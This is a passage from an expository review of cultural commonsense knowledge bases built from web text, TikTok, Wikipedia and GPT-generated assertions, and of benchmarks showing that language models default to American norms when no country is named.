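MANGO covers some 11,000 cultures, but very unevenly. The United States has 9,097 assertions and Maori culture has 73, while the average is about 15. Some labels, such as "Western countries" (5,788 assertions) and "Eastern countries" (1,849), are much broader than the country labels that critics already object to.

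Mechanical Turk workers rated MANGO's cultural relevance at 1.53 out of 2, compared with 1.42 for CANDLE. They agreed with one another only modestly, and about a fifth said they were unfamiliar with the cultures. They could look things up, but their ratings probably still depend partly on how plausible an assertion sounds to an outsider, and language models are good at producing plausible text.

MANGO is larger than CANDLE and was rated higher, but it did not clearly lead to better replies in conversation. Nguyen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 assertions from each collection for 100 conversations between people from different cultures, and human judges preferred the replies with MANGO and those with CANDLE 46% of the time each.

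### Social media and Wikipedia

Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) built *CultureBank* to record disagreement within a group, which CANDLE and MANGO don't do. They collected 720,000 English comments from TikTok videos tagged "culturaldifference" or "cultureshock". A language model extracted who does what and in which setting, and software clustered similar claims and dropped any cluster with fewer than five claims. Each entry has an agreement level, the share of its comments that support the claim. The level is 0.8 for the claim that Norwegians eat sweets only on Saturdays and 0.5 for the claim that tipping is uncommon in Australia.

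This number describes the people who commented, and a tourist's comment counts as much as a Norwegian's. Five comments are also too few for a precise percentage. Still, a program can use the number as a sign that Australians may not all treat tipping the same way.

CultureBank has 11,754 entries from TikTok and 11,236 from Reddit. Some describe groups that a list of countries would miss, such as international students. Annotators checked a sample of the TikTok entries, found related information online for 93% and judged 85% meaningful. Training on the collection had mixed effects. On questions written from CultureBank, the best of the trained versions of the model Mixtral scored 68.7, up from 66.9 before training. But on a separate test of how Americans and Indians interpret sentences, that version lost 3.6 points for the United States and 5.4 for India. Another version gained slightly.

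CultureAtlas has much finer labels. To build it, Fung, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *No Culture Left Behind*, started from Wikipedia pages on topics such as holidays and table manners in each country and followed links up to two steps away. They included pages in local languages, translated into English. Language models selected sentences about general customs, rewrote each one to make sense on its own and extracted details such as region, ethnicity, religion and age. The dataset has 127,000 sentences covering 193 countries, 1,089 states or provinces and 2,557 ethnolinguistic groups.

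The red envelopes of money that people give at Chinese New Year are an example of why regions matter. In Beijing and Shanghai, people give large sums to a few close relatives. In Guangdong, Hong Kong and Macau, they give small sums to many acquaintances.

Human judges accepted 93% of CultureAtlas's finished statements, but they saw only ten random samples from each processing step. ChatGPT scored about 93% at telling the true statements from false ones written by a language model, and did nearly as well for poorer countries as for rich ones. These results could reflect good knowledge of the cultures, training on the same Wikipedia pages, or false statements that were easy to spot.

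### Chains of actions from GPT-4o

These collections hold mostly separate facts, but many customs are sequences. An Indonesian wedding, for example, begins with a proposal and goes through several stages in order. The Cultural Commonsense Knowledge Graph, which Junior Tonga and colleagues published in January 2026, therefore links actions into chains. Culture "lives in sequences", according to *AI models are becoming cultural archives* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, the university where Tonga, the lead researcher, is a doctoral student.

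The resource uses five relations, modelled on ATOMIC's, that cover what someone needs to do before an action, what that person or others will want to do next, and how the action affects each of them. Its topics, divided into 65 subtopics, range from breakfast and greetings to inheritance and caring for toddlers.

Tonga and colleagues illustrate the method with breakfast in Indonesia. These are its steps, with actions that I have made up:

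1. The researchers give GPT-4o a country, a subtopic and a language, and ask for as many if-then statements as possible. One might be "If someone buys *nasi uduk* (rice cooked in coconut milk) from a street stall, they will want to eat it at home."
2. GPT-4o fills in the steps between the two actions. The buyer chooses side dishes, waits while the seller wraps the food and carries it home.
3. GPT-4o then continues from the second action. After eating at home, the buyer will want to set off for the office.
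4. Software compares each new action with those already in the graph. If "set off for the office" is similar enough to an existing "leave for work" (a score above 0.8), the existing wording replaces it, and the two chains join.
5. The new continuations go through steps 2 to 4 again, for three rounds in total.

Only statements about what somebody will want to do next are expanded this way, and at most six from each list go on to the next round. These limits slow the growth in the number of prompts.

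After removing duplicates and badly formed items, Tonga and colleagues had 37,363 assertions in English and 16,709 in the local languages. The English total includes England, which has only an English version. The other four countries had 28,670 assertions in English, still about 70% more than in the local languages.

Two native speakers from each country judged a sample that covered 50 chains in each language. The table shows the average percentage of "yes" answers.

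| Country | Language | Culturally relevant | Correct | Coherent chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | English | 40.0 | 96.6 | 82.9 |
| China | English | 80.8 | 86.9 | 70.2 |
| China | Chinese | 59.1 | 85.2 | 59.9 |
| Egypt | English | 56.9 | 89.2 | 96.1 |
| Egypt | Arabic | 13.4 | 82.8 | 89.9 |
| Japan | English | 72.7 | 88.3 | 42.9 |
| Japan | Japanese | 55.9 | 83.4 | 63.9 |
| Indonesia | English | 40.0 | 81.0 | 72.2 |
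| Indonesia | Indonesian | 42.1 | 70.7 | 73.9 |

Raters judged only 13.4% of the Arabic assertions culturally relevant to Egypt, but the rest were not necessarily false. Raters were supposed to call an assertion culturally relevant only if it was specific to the country, and not universal or common to many cultures. They judged 82.8% of the Arabic assertions correct, meaning that the two actions made sense and the relation between them was right. GPT-4o wrote in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language that Arab countries share, so it may have described customs that Egyptians have in common with their neighbours. An Egyptian could still take such customs for granted. Raters were not asked directly whether people in the country behave as the assertions describe.

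Tonga and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o expresses cultural knowledge best in English. Four countries had chains in both English and a local language, and the English chains were rated higher for correctness in all four and for relevance in three. But the English chains were not more coherent overall. About 72% of the local-language chains were coherent, compared with 70% of the English ones. Length may explain some of the difference, since the chains about Japan averaged 18 steps in English and four in Japanese. If each link has a 95% chance of being sound, a chain of four links has an 81% chance of being sound throughout (0.95⁴), and a chain of 18 has a 40% chance.

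Raters also looked for stereotypes in assertions about weddings and death. They found none for China in either language, but flagged 8% of the English assertions about Japan and 20% of those in Japanese. These percentages are rough because there were only 30 assertions in each language.

### How much the chains helped smaller models

Tonga and colleagues tested whether the graph could help models with at most 9 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. They used three-choice questions from IndoCulture, which covers everyday life in 11 Indonesian provinces, and ArabCulture, which covers everyday life in 13 Arab countries. The researchers added either the five most relevant assertions or the single most relevant chain to the prompt. They also tried using MANGO's assertions and asking the model to reason step by step. The next table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage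 points, for 12 models with English prompts.

| Added to the prompt | IndoCulture | ArabCulture |
|---|---|---|
| Five MANGO assertions | +0.6 | −1.3 |
| Five English assertions | +0.8 | −0.7 |
| One English chain | +0.7 | −1.5 |
| Five local-language assertions | +1.0 | +0.4 |
| One local-language chain | +1.2 | −1.2 |
| Request for step-by-step reasoning | −3.8 | −4.6 |

These average gains are small, and on ArabCulture most of the additions hurt performance. When the prompts were in Arabic, every addition lowered the average by more than a point. With English prompts, the local-language material helped more than the English material, although raters had mostly preferred the English assertions, so rater preference is evidently a poor guide to what will help a model.

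The averages also hide large differences between models. With five Arabic assertions, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 49.3% to 59.6% on ArabCulture, but the instruction-trained version of Gemma2-9B fell from 57.3% to 42.9%. Without the assertions, half the models scored within two points of the 33% expected from guessing. The graph also covers only Egypt, one of ArabCulture's 13 countries, and an Egyptian custom may mislead a model answering a question about Morocco.

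The graph helped more with writing. Three models wrote five-sentence stories in English set in China, Indonesia and Egypt, and native speakers rated how well each story fitted the country. Adding a chain improved the average rating for every model and country. Llama 3.1's stories about Egypt improved most, from 6.3 to 8.7 out of 10, while MANGO's assertions raised them only to 7.0. Results were less consistent for stories in the local languages. A chain gives a writer a plausible order of events, which is more useful for a story than for a multiple-choice question.

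### Comparing the methods

| Collection | Source | Unit of culture | Size | Measured quality | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CANDLE | English web pages | 386 places, religions and occupations | 60,000 clusters | cultural relevance 1.42 out of 2 | 12 hours of computing for countries, after 2 days of preparation |
| MANGO | GPT-3.5 | about 11,000 groups that GPT-3.5 named | 167,396 assertions | cultural relevance 1.53 out of 2 | $112 |
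| CultureBank | TikTok and Reddit comments | 730 groups (TikTok) and 1,850 (Reddit) | 22,990 entries | 93–94% traceable online | about 6,900 GPU-hours for the extraction step |
| CultureAtlas | Wikipedia | countries, regions, cities and ethnolinguistic groups | 127,000 sentences | 93% accepted | language-model processing of 41,000 pages |
| Cultural Commonsense Knowledge Graph | GPT-4o | five countries | 54,072 assertions | 81–97% correct in English, 71–85% in local languages | repeated GPT-4o prompts; no total published |

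Only the two scores out of 2 come from the same test. The percentages measure different things. None of the five projects measured how much of a culture's everyday knowledge its collection contains.

### What outsiders find remarkable

Commonsense is hard to extract from the web partly because people rarely write it down, as Nguyen (2024) notes in *Large-Scale Acquisition of Refined Commonsense Knowledge*, the doctoral thesis behind CANDLE and MANGO. But people do explain customs to outsiders. A guidebook to Japan for Americans will probably mention that nobody tips, which a Japanese writer has no reason to tell Japanese readers. Web extraction can find cultural commonsense largely because of such texts.

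CANDLE and CultureBank draw only on English text, so they probably record mostly what surprises English speakers, much as a guidebook describes how a place differs from its readers' home. If Japan and the United States share a custom that Korea doesn't, people writing in English have little reason to mention it, though a Korean visitor to Tokyo would need to know about it.

Shi and colleagues admit that their hashtags may lead the collection to overemphasise striking differences and leave out mundane habits, because people tend to post when something has surprised or shocked them. Their instructions to the extraction model also excluded practices common to several cultures. This adds to the problem that Zhou and colleagues raised, that text about a group may record its reputation instead of its habits.

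A system could store only cultural differences and inherit everything else from general commonsense, as Cyc's contexts did. This is safe only if a missing entry means that the general rule holds. In a collection from the web, an entry may be missing just because nobody thought the custom was worth mentioning.

Asking about ordinary topics is a better remedy. Tonga and colleagues' list includes morning activities, housework and transport, so GPT-4o had to write about routine days as well as festivals. The results then scored lower on their measure of cultural relevance, because much of a routine day in Cairo is the same elsewhere. It would be fairer to ask raters whether people in their country would expect what the text describes, and to record separately whether it is distinctive.

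### When the source is a language model

Collecting cultural knowledge from a language model can be criticized as circular. Developers want these collections because models' knowledge of some cultures is poor, but the models that generate the collections have the same weakness. If GPT-4o has learned 90% of one country's everyday customs and 30% of another's, more prompting can't reliably supply the missing 70% and may produce fluent guesses instead.

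Nguyen and colleagues concede much of this about MANGO. OpenAI hasn't documented GPT-3.5's training, so outsiders can't check it for systematic gaps, and users can't trace an assertion to a source as they can with CANDLE. MANGO counts how often GPT-3.5 generated each assertion, but this measures how readily the model repeats a claim, not how many people or even web pages support it. Researchers at MBZUAI likewise call language models unreliable as cultural archives.

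CANDLE's quiz came close to testing the objection directly. Nguyen and colleagues tested GPT-3 with CANDLE's sentences, which were drawn from the web, and with relevant sentences that GPT-3 had written itself. CANDLE's sentences raised its score from 77.0% to 81.4%, while its own sentences lowered it slightly, to 75.4%. GPT-3's own writing didn't supply the facts it needed but lacked or couldn't recall.

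In MANGO's dialogue tests, by contrast, GPT-3.5 improved its replies with assertions it had written itself. In one example, an American in Tokyo wants to leave 10,000 yen for an 8,000-yen meal. Without MANGO's assertions, GPT-3.5 had the Japanese friend thank him for a generous tip. Given the assertion that tipping in Japan can seem rude, it had the friend tell him that 8,000 was enough. The model had already generated this fact for MANGO but hadn't used it in its first reply. The tests included only situations for which MANGO had a relevant assertion, so they couldn't show what happens when the source model lacks the relevant knowledge.

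I think the objection therefore holds when a model lacks knowledge, but not when it has the knowledge and fails to use it. A collection can also transfer knowledge from a stronger model to a weaker one, as Tonga and colleagues intended, though the gaps in the stronger model's knowledge will carry over.

Another reply, from Nguyen's thesis, is that people can inspect and correct a written collection. But Nguyen and colleagues paid about six cents per rating and used three raters per assertion. At that rate, checking all of MANGO would cost around $30,000, about 270 times what it cost to generate. Finding raters from thousands of cultures would be even harder. Raters who see only what the model wrote can remove false assertions, but they won't notice what is missing.

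To fill the gaps, people from the culture must contribute their own knowledge. In *Can LLM Generate Culturally Relevant Commonsense QA Data?*, Putri, Haznitrama and colleagues used language models and human annotators to create about 4,500 questions in Indonesian and Sundanese, a regional language of Indonesia. *Global PIQA* showed that researchers can recruit native speakers in dozens of countries to write questions about their own surroundings. Both projects produced tests, but the same contributors could write assertions for a knowledge base.

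A small survey could also measure what a generated collection lacks. Researchers could ask 20 Egyptians to describe an ordinary breakfast from start to finish, without showing them any of GPT-4o's assertions, and count how many of the steps they mention are missing from the graph.

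## What language models assume when no culture is named

The gaps in commonsense collections would matter much less if language models had learned each culture's everyday knowledge from ordinary text. Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues (2024) tested whether they had in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Large Language Models for Cultural Commonsense*, using models from 2023, including GPT-4. The tests covered China, India, Iran, Kenya and the United States, and a main language of each.

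### Four tasks from 2024

Each of their four tasks isolates something different:

- Question answering: the model completes a sentence such as "The driver seat of a car is on the ___ side in China" from a list of options. This tests whether it can recall the practice of a named country.
- Country prediction: the model sees a sentence from CANDLE with the country's name removed, and has to supply the name. This tests the link in the other direction, from custom to country.
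- Verification: the model judges whether a general fact, such as that water freezes when cooled, is true in a named country. The right answer is always "true", so differences between countries show how much the name distracts the model.
- Association: the model picks the one country out of five where a general fact is most likely to be true. Every choice is equally good, so a preference shows which country it falls back on.

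The table gives GPT-4's results in English, in percent. For association, the figure is how often it picked the country.

| Task | US | China | India | Iran | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 81 | 85 | 81 | 44 | 53 |
| Country prediction | 70 | 80 | 90 | 62 | 45 |
| Verification | 87 | 88 | 87 | 87 | 87 |
| Association | 59 | 20 | 8 | 1 | 12 |

GPT-4 did as well on China and India as on the United States, so it wasn't weaker on non-Western countries in general. It did less well on Iran and Kenya, probably because less of the training text describes them. The country-prediction scores are harder to compare because a sentence about spending a lot on clothes fits more countries than one about Ayurveda.

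Taken together, the models in the association task chose the United States 2.7 times as often as the next country and 6.8 times as often as Kenya. These ratios overstate the preference, because the prompt required a single country and Shen and colleagues discarded replies saying that the fact holds everywhere. The verification scores show that GPT-4 accepted the same sort of facts equally often for all five countries. The association task therefore measures which country a model picks when a fact fits several.

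Asking in the local language usually didn't help. GPT-4 answered 51% of the questions about Iran correctly in Farsi, up from 44% in English, but it did worse on Kenya in Swahili and on India in Hindi. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) offers an explanation. The study tested about 80 models across 13 locales on culture-specific and culture-neutral questions, in English and in the local language. Suppose, with invented figures, that switching to Swahili lowers a model's score on neutral questions from 80% to 60% but leaves its score on Kenyan questions at 50%. Swahili must be giving the model better access to Kenyan knowledge, which offsets its weaker Swahili. The study found this kind of advantage in nearly all settings. Developers could therefore get better answers about a culture by improving a model's command of the local language.

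### One question, three abilities

Suppose that someone asks an assistant, "How long should I set aside for a wedding?" Answering well can call on three abilities:

- Recall: if the user adds "in Chennai", the assistant has to know that weddings there often last several days.
- Choosing a default: if the user names no place and gives no other clue, any single answer rests on an assumption about whose wedding it is.
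- Noticing: the assistant has to recognise that the answer varies by place, so that it can say so or ask.

Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026) divide the task similarly in *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI*. They say a model should detect that a request depends on culture, work out which culture applies and then answer competently. When there are no clues to the culture, they add, the model should acknowledge the ambiguity and avoid a Western default.

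Success at recall, defaults or noticing is poor evidence of success at the others. A model could correctly describe the wedding customs of every country and still tell every user to keep an afternoon free for a wedding. Another could reply with a sensible question about where the wedding is, then give no useful answer about weddings in Chennai. Shen and colleagues tested recall thoroughly and defaults a little. They didn't test noticing, and their scoring rule for the association task discarded the replies that came closest to showing it.

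### Recall when the country is named

*SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test of recall, a competition covering more than 30 pairings of a language with a country or region. Local people answered questions about topics such as food, work and family, including when people in their region typically have dinner. The organisers had extended an older, public set of questions to 17 more pairings. Some entries got perfect scores on parts of the older set, which suggests that models had trained on it, so the organisers based their main results on the new data.

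On the new data, GPT-4.1 with simple instructions got 92.7% of the multiple-choice questions right, and the best competing system got 94.8%. On short-answer questions, GPT-4.1 averaged only 59.5%, and no ranked team beat it.

Part of this gap comes from the format. The wrong options in the multiple-choice questions are answers from other countries, so a model can often pick the right answer by recognising what sounds Moroccan or Japanese. The short answers also had to match a stored answer almost word for word. When people checked one team's Persian answers, the team's score rose by 18 percentage points. But strict marking doesn't easily explain the differences between places. GPT-4.1 scored 85.2% on short answers about Singapore in English and 31.2% on those about Morocco in Arabic. Asking about Morocco in English raised the score only to 43.4%, so language accounts for part of the difference.

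*CultureForest* (2026) tries to separate knowing a norm from reasoning with it. Its 5,378 questions cover 53 countries and regions, and each describes a situation in which three local norms apply. In the easy version, the model chooses from four courses of action, only one of which respects all three norms. In the medium version, it judges whether each option is appropriate and must get all four right. In the hard version, the model is given no options and writes its own advice. A smaller model then scores the advice from −100 to 100 based on whether it follows, ignores or breaks each norm.

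| Model | Easy (%) | Medium (%) | Hard (−100 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4 | 53.3 | 51.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3 | 50.6 | 57.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.6 | 52.2 | 56.4 |

The fall from easy to medium may partly reflect stricter scoring, since a model that judges each option correctly 85% of the time, independently, would get all four right only 52% of the time (0.85⁴). On the hard questions, GPT-5.2 followed 66% of the norms that the researchers classed as strict, left about 33% unaddressed and broke only about 0.5%, so its advice was incomplete much more often than wrong. Leaving out a norm is often reasonable, because the model isn't told which three norms the question was built around.

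The evidence about reasoning is more convincing. The researchers tested whether each model accepted a norm and rejected its opposite. GPT-5.2 passed this test on fewer norms than the other leading models, yet did best on the medium questions. When the researchers put all three norms in the prompt, every model improved, but none gained a large lead and all still made mistakes. Similarly, an assistant could correctly state that weddings in Chennai last for days and still suggest a flight home the same evening.

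### Defaults when no country is named

In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) tested which place language models assume when a question doesn't name one. They wrote 44 questions whose answers depend on the place, such as "What is the emergency phone number?", and had them translated into 12 languages. They tested the questions on 32 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

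In the 11 languages other than English, the American answer appeared in 50% of replies on average. Some overlap is expected because countries can share an answer. In Mor-Lan and colleagues' data, for instance, the legal drinking age is 21 in both Indonesia and the United States. They calculated that such coincidences would produce the American answer in 26% of replies, about half the observed rate.

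Most of these replies weren't plainly wrong. In 17.5% of all replies, the model gave the local answer and added the American one. In another 8.7%, it chose an answer that matched the American one but was also valid somewhere the language is spoken. For example, it gave 911 as the emergency number for a question in Spanish, which is right in Mexico but not in Spain, where the number is 112. The American answer replaced the local one altogether in only 6.5% of replies, as when a model asked in French about the signing of "the constitution" gave the date of the American one. This last figure is the best measure of clear harm, though for users in Spain some of the 911 answers could reasonably be counted too.

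These questions are about laws and official facts. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) tests customs instead, using 9,261 situations from 75 countries. In one from Indonesia, a birthday guest hands the host a wrapped present, and the model has to say what the host should do with it. The local norm is to open it later. The table shows how often, in percent, the model's advice fitted the local norm when it answered in its own words.

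| What the prompt gave besides the situation | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.7 | 40.4 | 51.9 |
| The country | 58.2 | 63.2 | 74.5 |
| The country and the true norm | 92.6 | 93.1 | 95.5 |
| The country and a false norm | 17.6 | 16.2 | 42.9 |

When the prompt named no country, the advice fitted Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States 22 to 26 percentage points more often than the other countries. Naming the country cut this gap to between 7 and 9 points. Arif and colleagues also compared each model's internal state just before it answered, with and without the country's name. Naming the United States changed the state least in all three models, which suggests that they were already answering roughly as they would for an American.

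These three models are small, but Eriksson and colleagues found something similar in GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They had each model rate their 150 everyday scenarios without naming a society, and compared these ratings with the ones it gave for each of 90 named societies. The United States was the closest match for three models and the second closest for the fourth. But when the researchers compared the same ratings with people's survey answers, the United States ranked only between 4th and 24th. Each model's default is therefore its own version of American norms, which Americans might not recognise.

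The default culture is often American, but it varies by topic and model. Miao and colleagues asked models to guess a user's country without any clues. The models mostly declined, but when they did guess, their most common answer was the United States. The same models gave prices in dollars but mostly used metric units for temperature and distance. The frequency of the units in text doesn't fully explain the use of metric, because a search of a large web collection found imperial units of speed more often than metric ones. *CulTrace* (2025), a study of models' internal processing, found that a small Llama model tended to default to Japan. A developer would therefore have to check the defaults for each topic and model.

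It is also unclear what a good default for the wedding question would be. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of the people who ask need part of a day and 30% need several days. "Keep an afternoon and evening free" is the best single answer, but it is wrong for the 30%. A reply that gives both lengths and says where each is usual would serve both groups and take only one more sentence, but a model will write it only if it detects that the answer varies.

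### Noticing that the question depends on culture

Researchers have studied noticing less than the other two abilities. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, studied ambiguous questions in general, including some whose answers depend on the country, such as when a television series starts. They tested ten models, the newest being GPT-4.1, on 1,000 trivia questions, 575 of which were ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models flagged between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous ones. They also flagged many clear ones, so their success came partly from a tendency to call questions ambiguous whether or not they were.

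When simply asked to answer an ambiguous question, the same models almost always did. Even the Claude models, which asked for clarification most often, did so for at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made these requests rarer. Newer models may behave differently, and the study probably understates how often models notice ambiguity, because it would count a reply as a direct answer if it listed two answers without asking for clarification.

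Mor-Lan and colleagues compared models before and after instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests. The tuned versions gave more answers per question, each valid in some place, which spread their answers more evenly among countries that share a language. But the models whose lists grew most also increased most in how often they gave the American answer (a correlation of 0.95). Tuning seems to have taught them to hedge, with the United States as the usual point of comparison. The longer lists can still include the right answer, as when a Korean asks for "my" international dialling code and gets Korea's, America's and Japan's.

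### Comparing the remedies

The obvious use for a cultural knowledge base is retrieval, which means looking up relevant statements and adding them to the prompt. Arif and colleagues' figures show how much this could achieve. When the prompt included the country and the true norm, even the smallest model's advice fitted the norm 93% of the time.

Their last row shows that when the prompt contained a false norm, the models followed it and did worse than with no information at all. This is a risk for any collection that a language model wrote or that has gone out of date, since it may contain false norms. The models hadn't lost the right answer, because when Arif and colleagues blocked Llama and Gemma from using the false statement internally, they did about as well as if they had never seen it. Additional training on examples with false norms raised performance on such prompts to between 85%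 and 93%, even for countries that weren't in the training examples, and made the models only slightly worse at using true norms.

In the SemEval competition, retrieval brought no clear advantage. The top short-answer team used it with GPT-5.2 and only matched GPT-4.1 without it. Another team found that it helped with Japan and Ethiopia but sometimes made answers about Britain and the United States worse. *Simorgh at SemEval-2026 task 7* (Bayrami Asl Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara, 2026) describes a system that gave a 30% bonus to passages that mentioned the right region but still did much worse in languages with little training text, such as Amharic and Hausa. The Cultural Commonsense Knowledge Graph also raised small models' scores on multiple-choice tests by only about a point. Retrieval has a more basic limit for the wedding question, because a program can't look up the right country's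 weddings until it knows the country.

Stating the user's background in the prompt tells the model which country to assume, but models respond unevenly. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) measured how far models' survey answers were from those of people in six countries. With no culture specified, GPT-5's answers were 87 units from those of people in the United States and 255 from those of people in Japan. Specifying Japan reduced GPT-5's distance from Japan only to 253, while the same kind of prompt reduced DeepSeek-V3.1's from 252 to 98. When the prompt specified Iran, GPT-5's answers were much closer to China's (84) than to Iran's (203). The survey covered values, and prompts may work better for customs, as they did for Arif and colleagues. Even then, the user's background can be the wrong information, as it is for the man in Ohio who is invited to a wedding in Chennai.

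Asking the user avoids that mistake, at the price of a short delay. A question is worth asking when

P(wrong answer) × cost of a wrong answer > cost of asking.

If a wrong answer is ten times as much trouble as an extra question, the assistant should ask whenever it has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. With the invented figures above, that chance is well over 10% for the wedding question, but cultural differences wouldn't justify a follow-up to "How long should I boil an egg?" An assistant can often answer and ask in the same reply, by giving the likely answer, naming the main exception and asking where the wedding is.

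### Will larger models and more data be enough?

The last remedy is more training data, usually together with a larger model. The case for it is strong when the problem is recall. Larger models scored higher on average in both Shen and colleagues' tests and *CultureForest*, and Miao and colleagues found that they were better at applying what they had inferred about a user. If a model can recall little about Moroccan kitchens because its training data contains little about them, adding more Moroccan text is the natural remedy.

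In *CultureForest*, larger models did better overall, but the gap between their best and worst regions didn't shrink. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that when a prompt named the country, the more accurate models gave the American answer in a larger share of their errors. They treat this as evidence that scaling won't remove the bias, but the number of American answers could still fall as their share of errors rises. For example, if a better model made ten errors instead of 30, and the share that were American answers rose from 20% to 40%, the number of American answers would fall from six to four.

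Critics have a stronger argument when a question names no country. Madhusudan and colleagues said of customs within India that more data can't settle a disagreement in which both sides are right, and the same applies here. More text about weddings would give a model a more exact average, but it wouldn't supply the missing fact about a particular user's wedding. Text from a wider range of countries would change the average, and therefore which users get the wrong answer.

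Defenders of scale can reply that a larger model needs fewer clues. It might infer India from a price in rupees mentioned three messages earlier, and it might learn from examples of good conversation to ask when it finds no clue. Both are plausible, but the second depends heavily on what developers reward. Su and Cardie suspect that models seldom ask because human raters prefer a direct answer. Instruction tuning can also change the defaults a model learned in pretraining. In the models Mor-Lan and colleagues compared, tuning increased the American bias, and larger models were more biased both before and after tuning.

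Scale will probably fix much of what models get wrong about named countries. When no country is named, developers need to train models to notice whether the answer depends on the country, and test whether they do. Most current benchmarks don't test this. Developers could mix questions whose answers vary by country, like the one about weddings, with questions whose answers don't, like the one about eggs. They could leave the country out of all of them, and give models credit for asking about the country when it matters and for simply answering when it doesn't.
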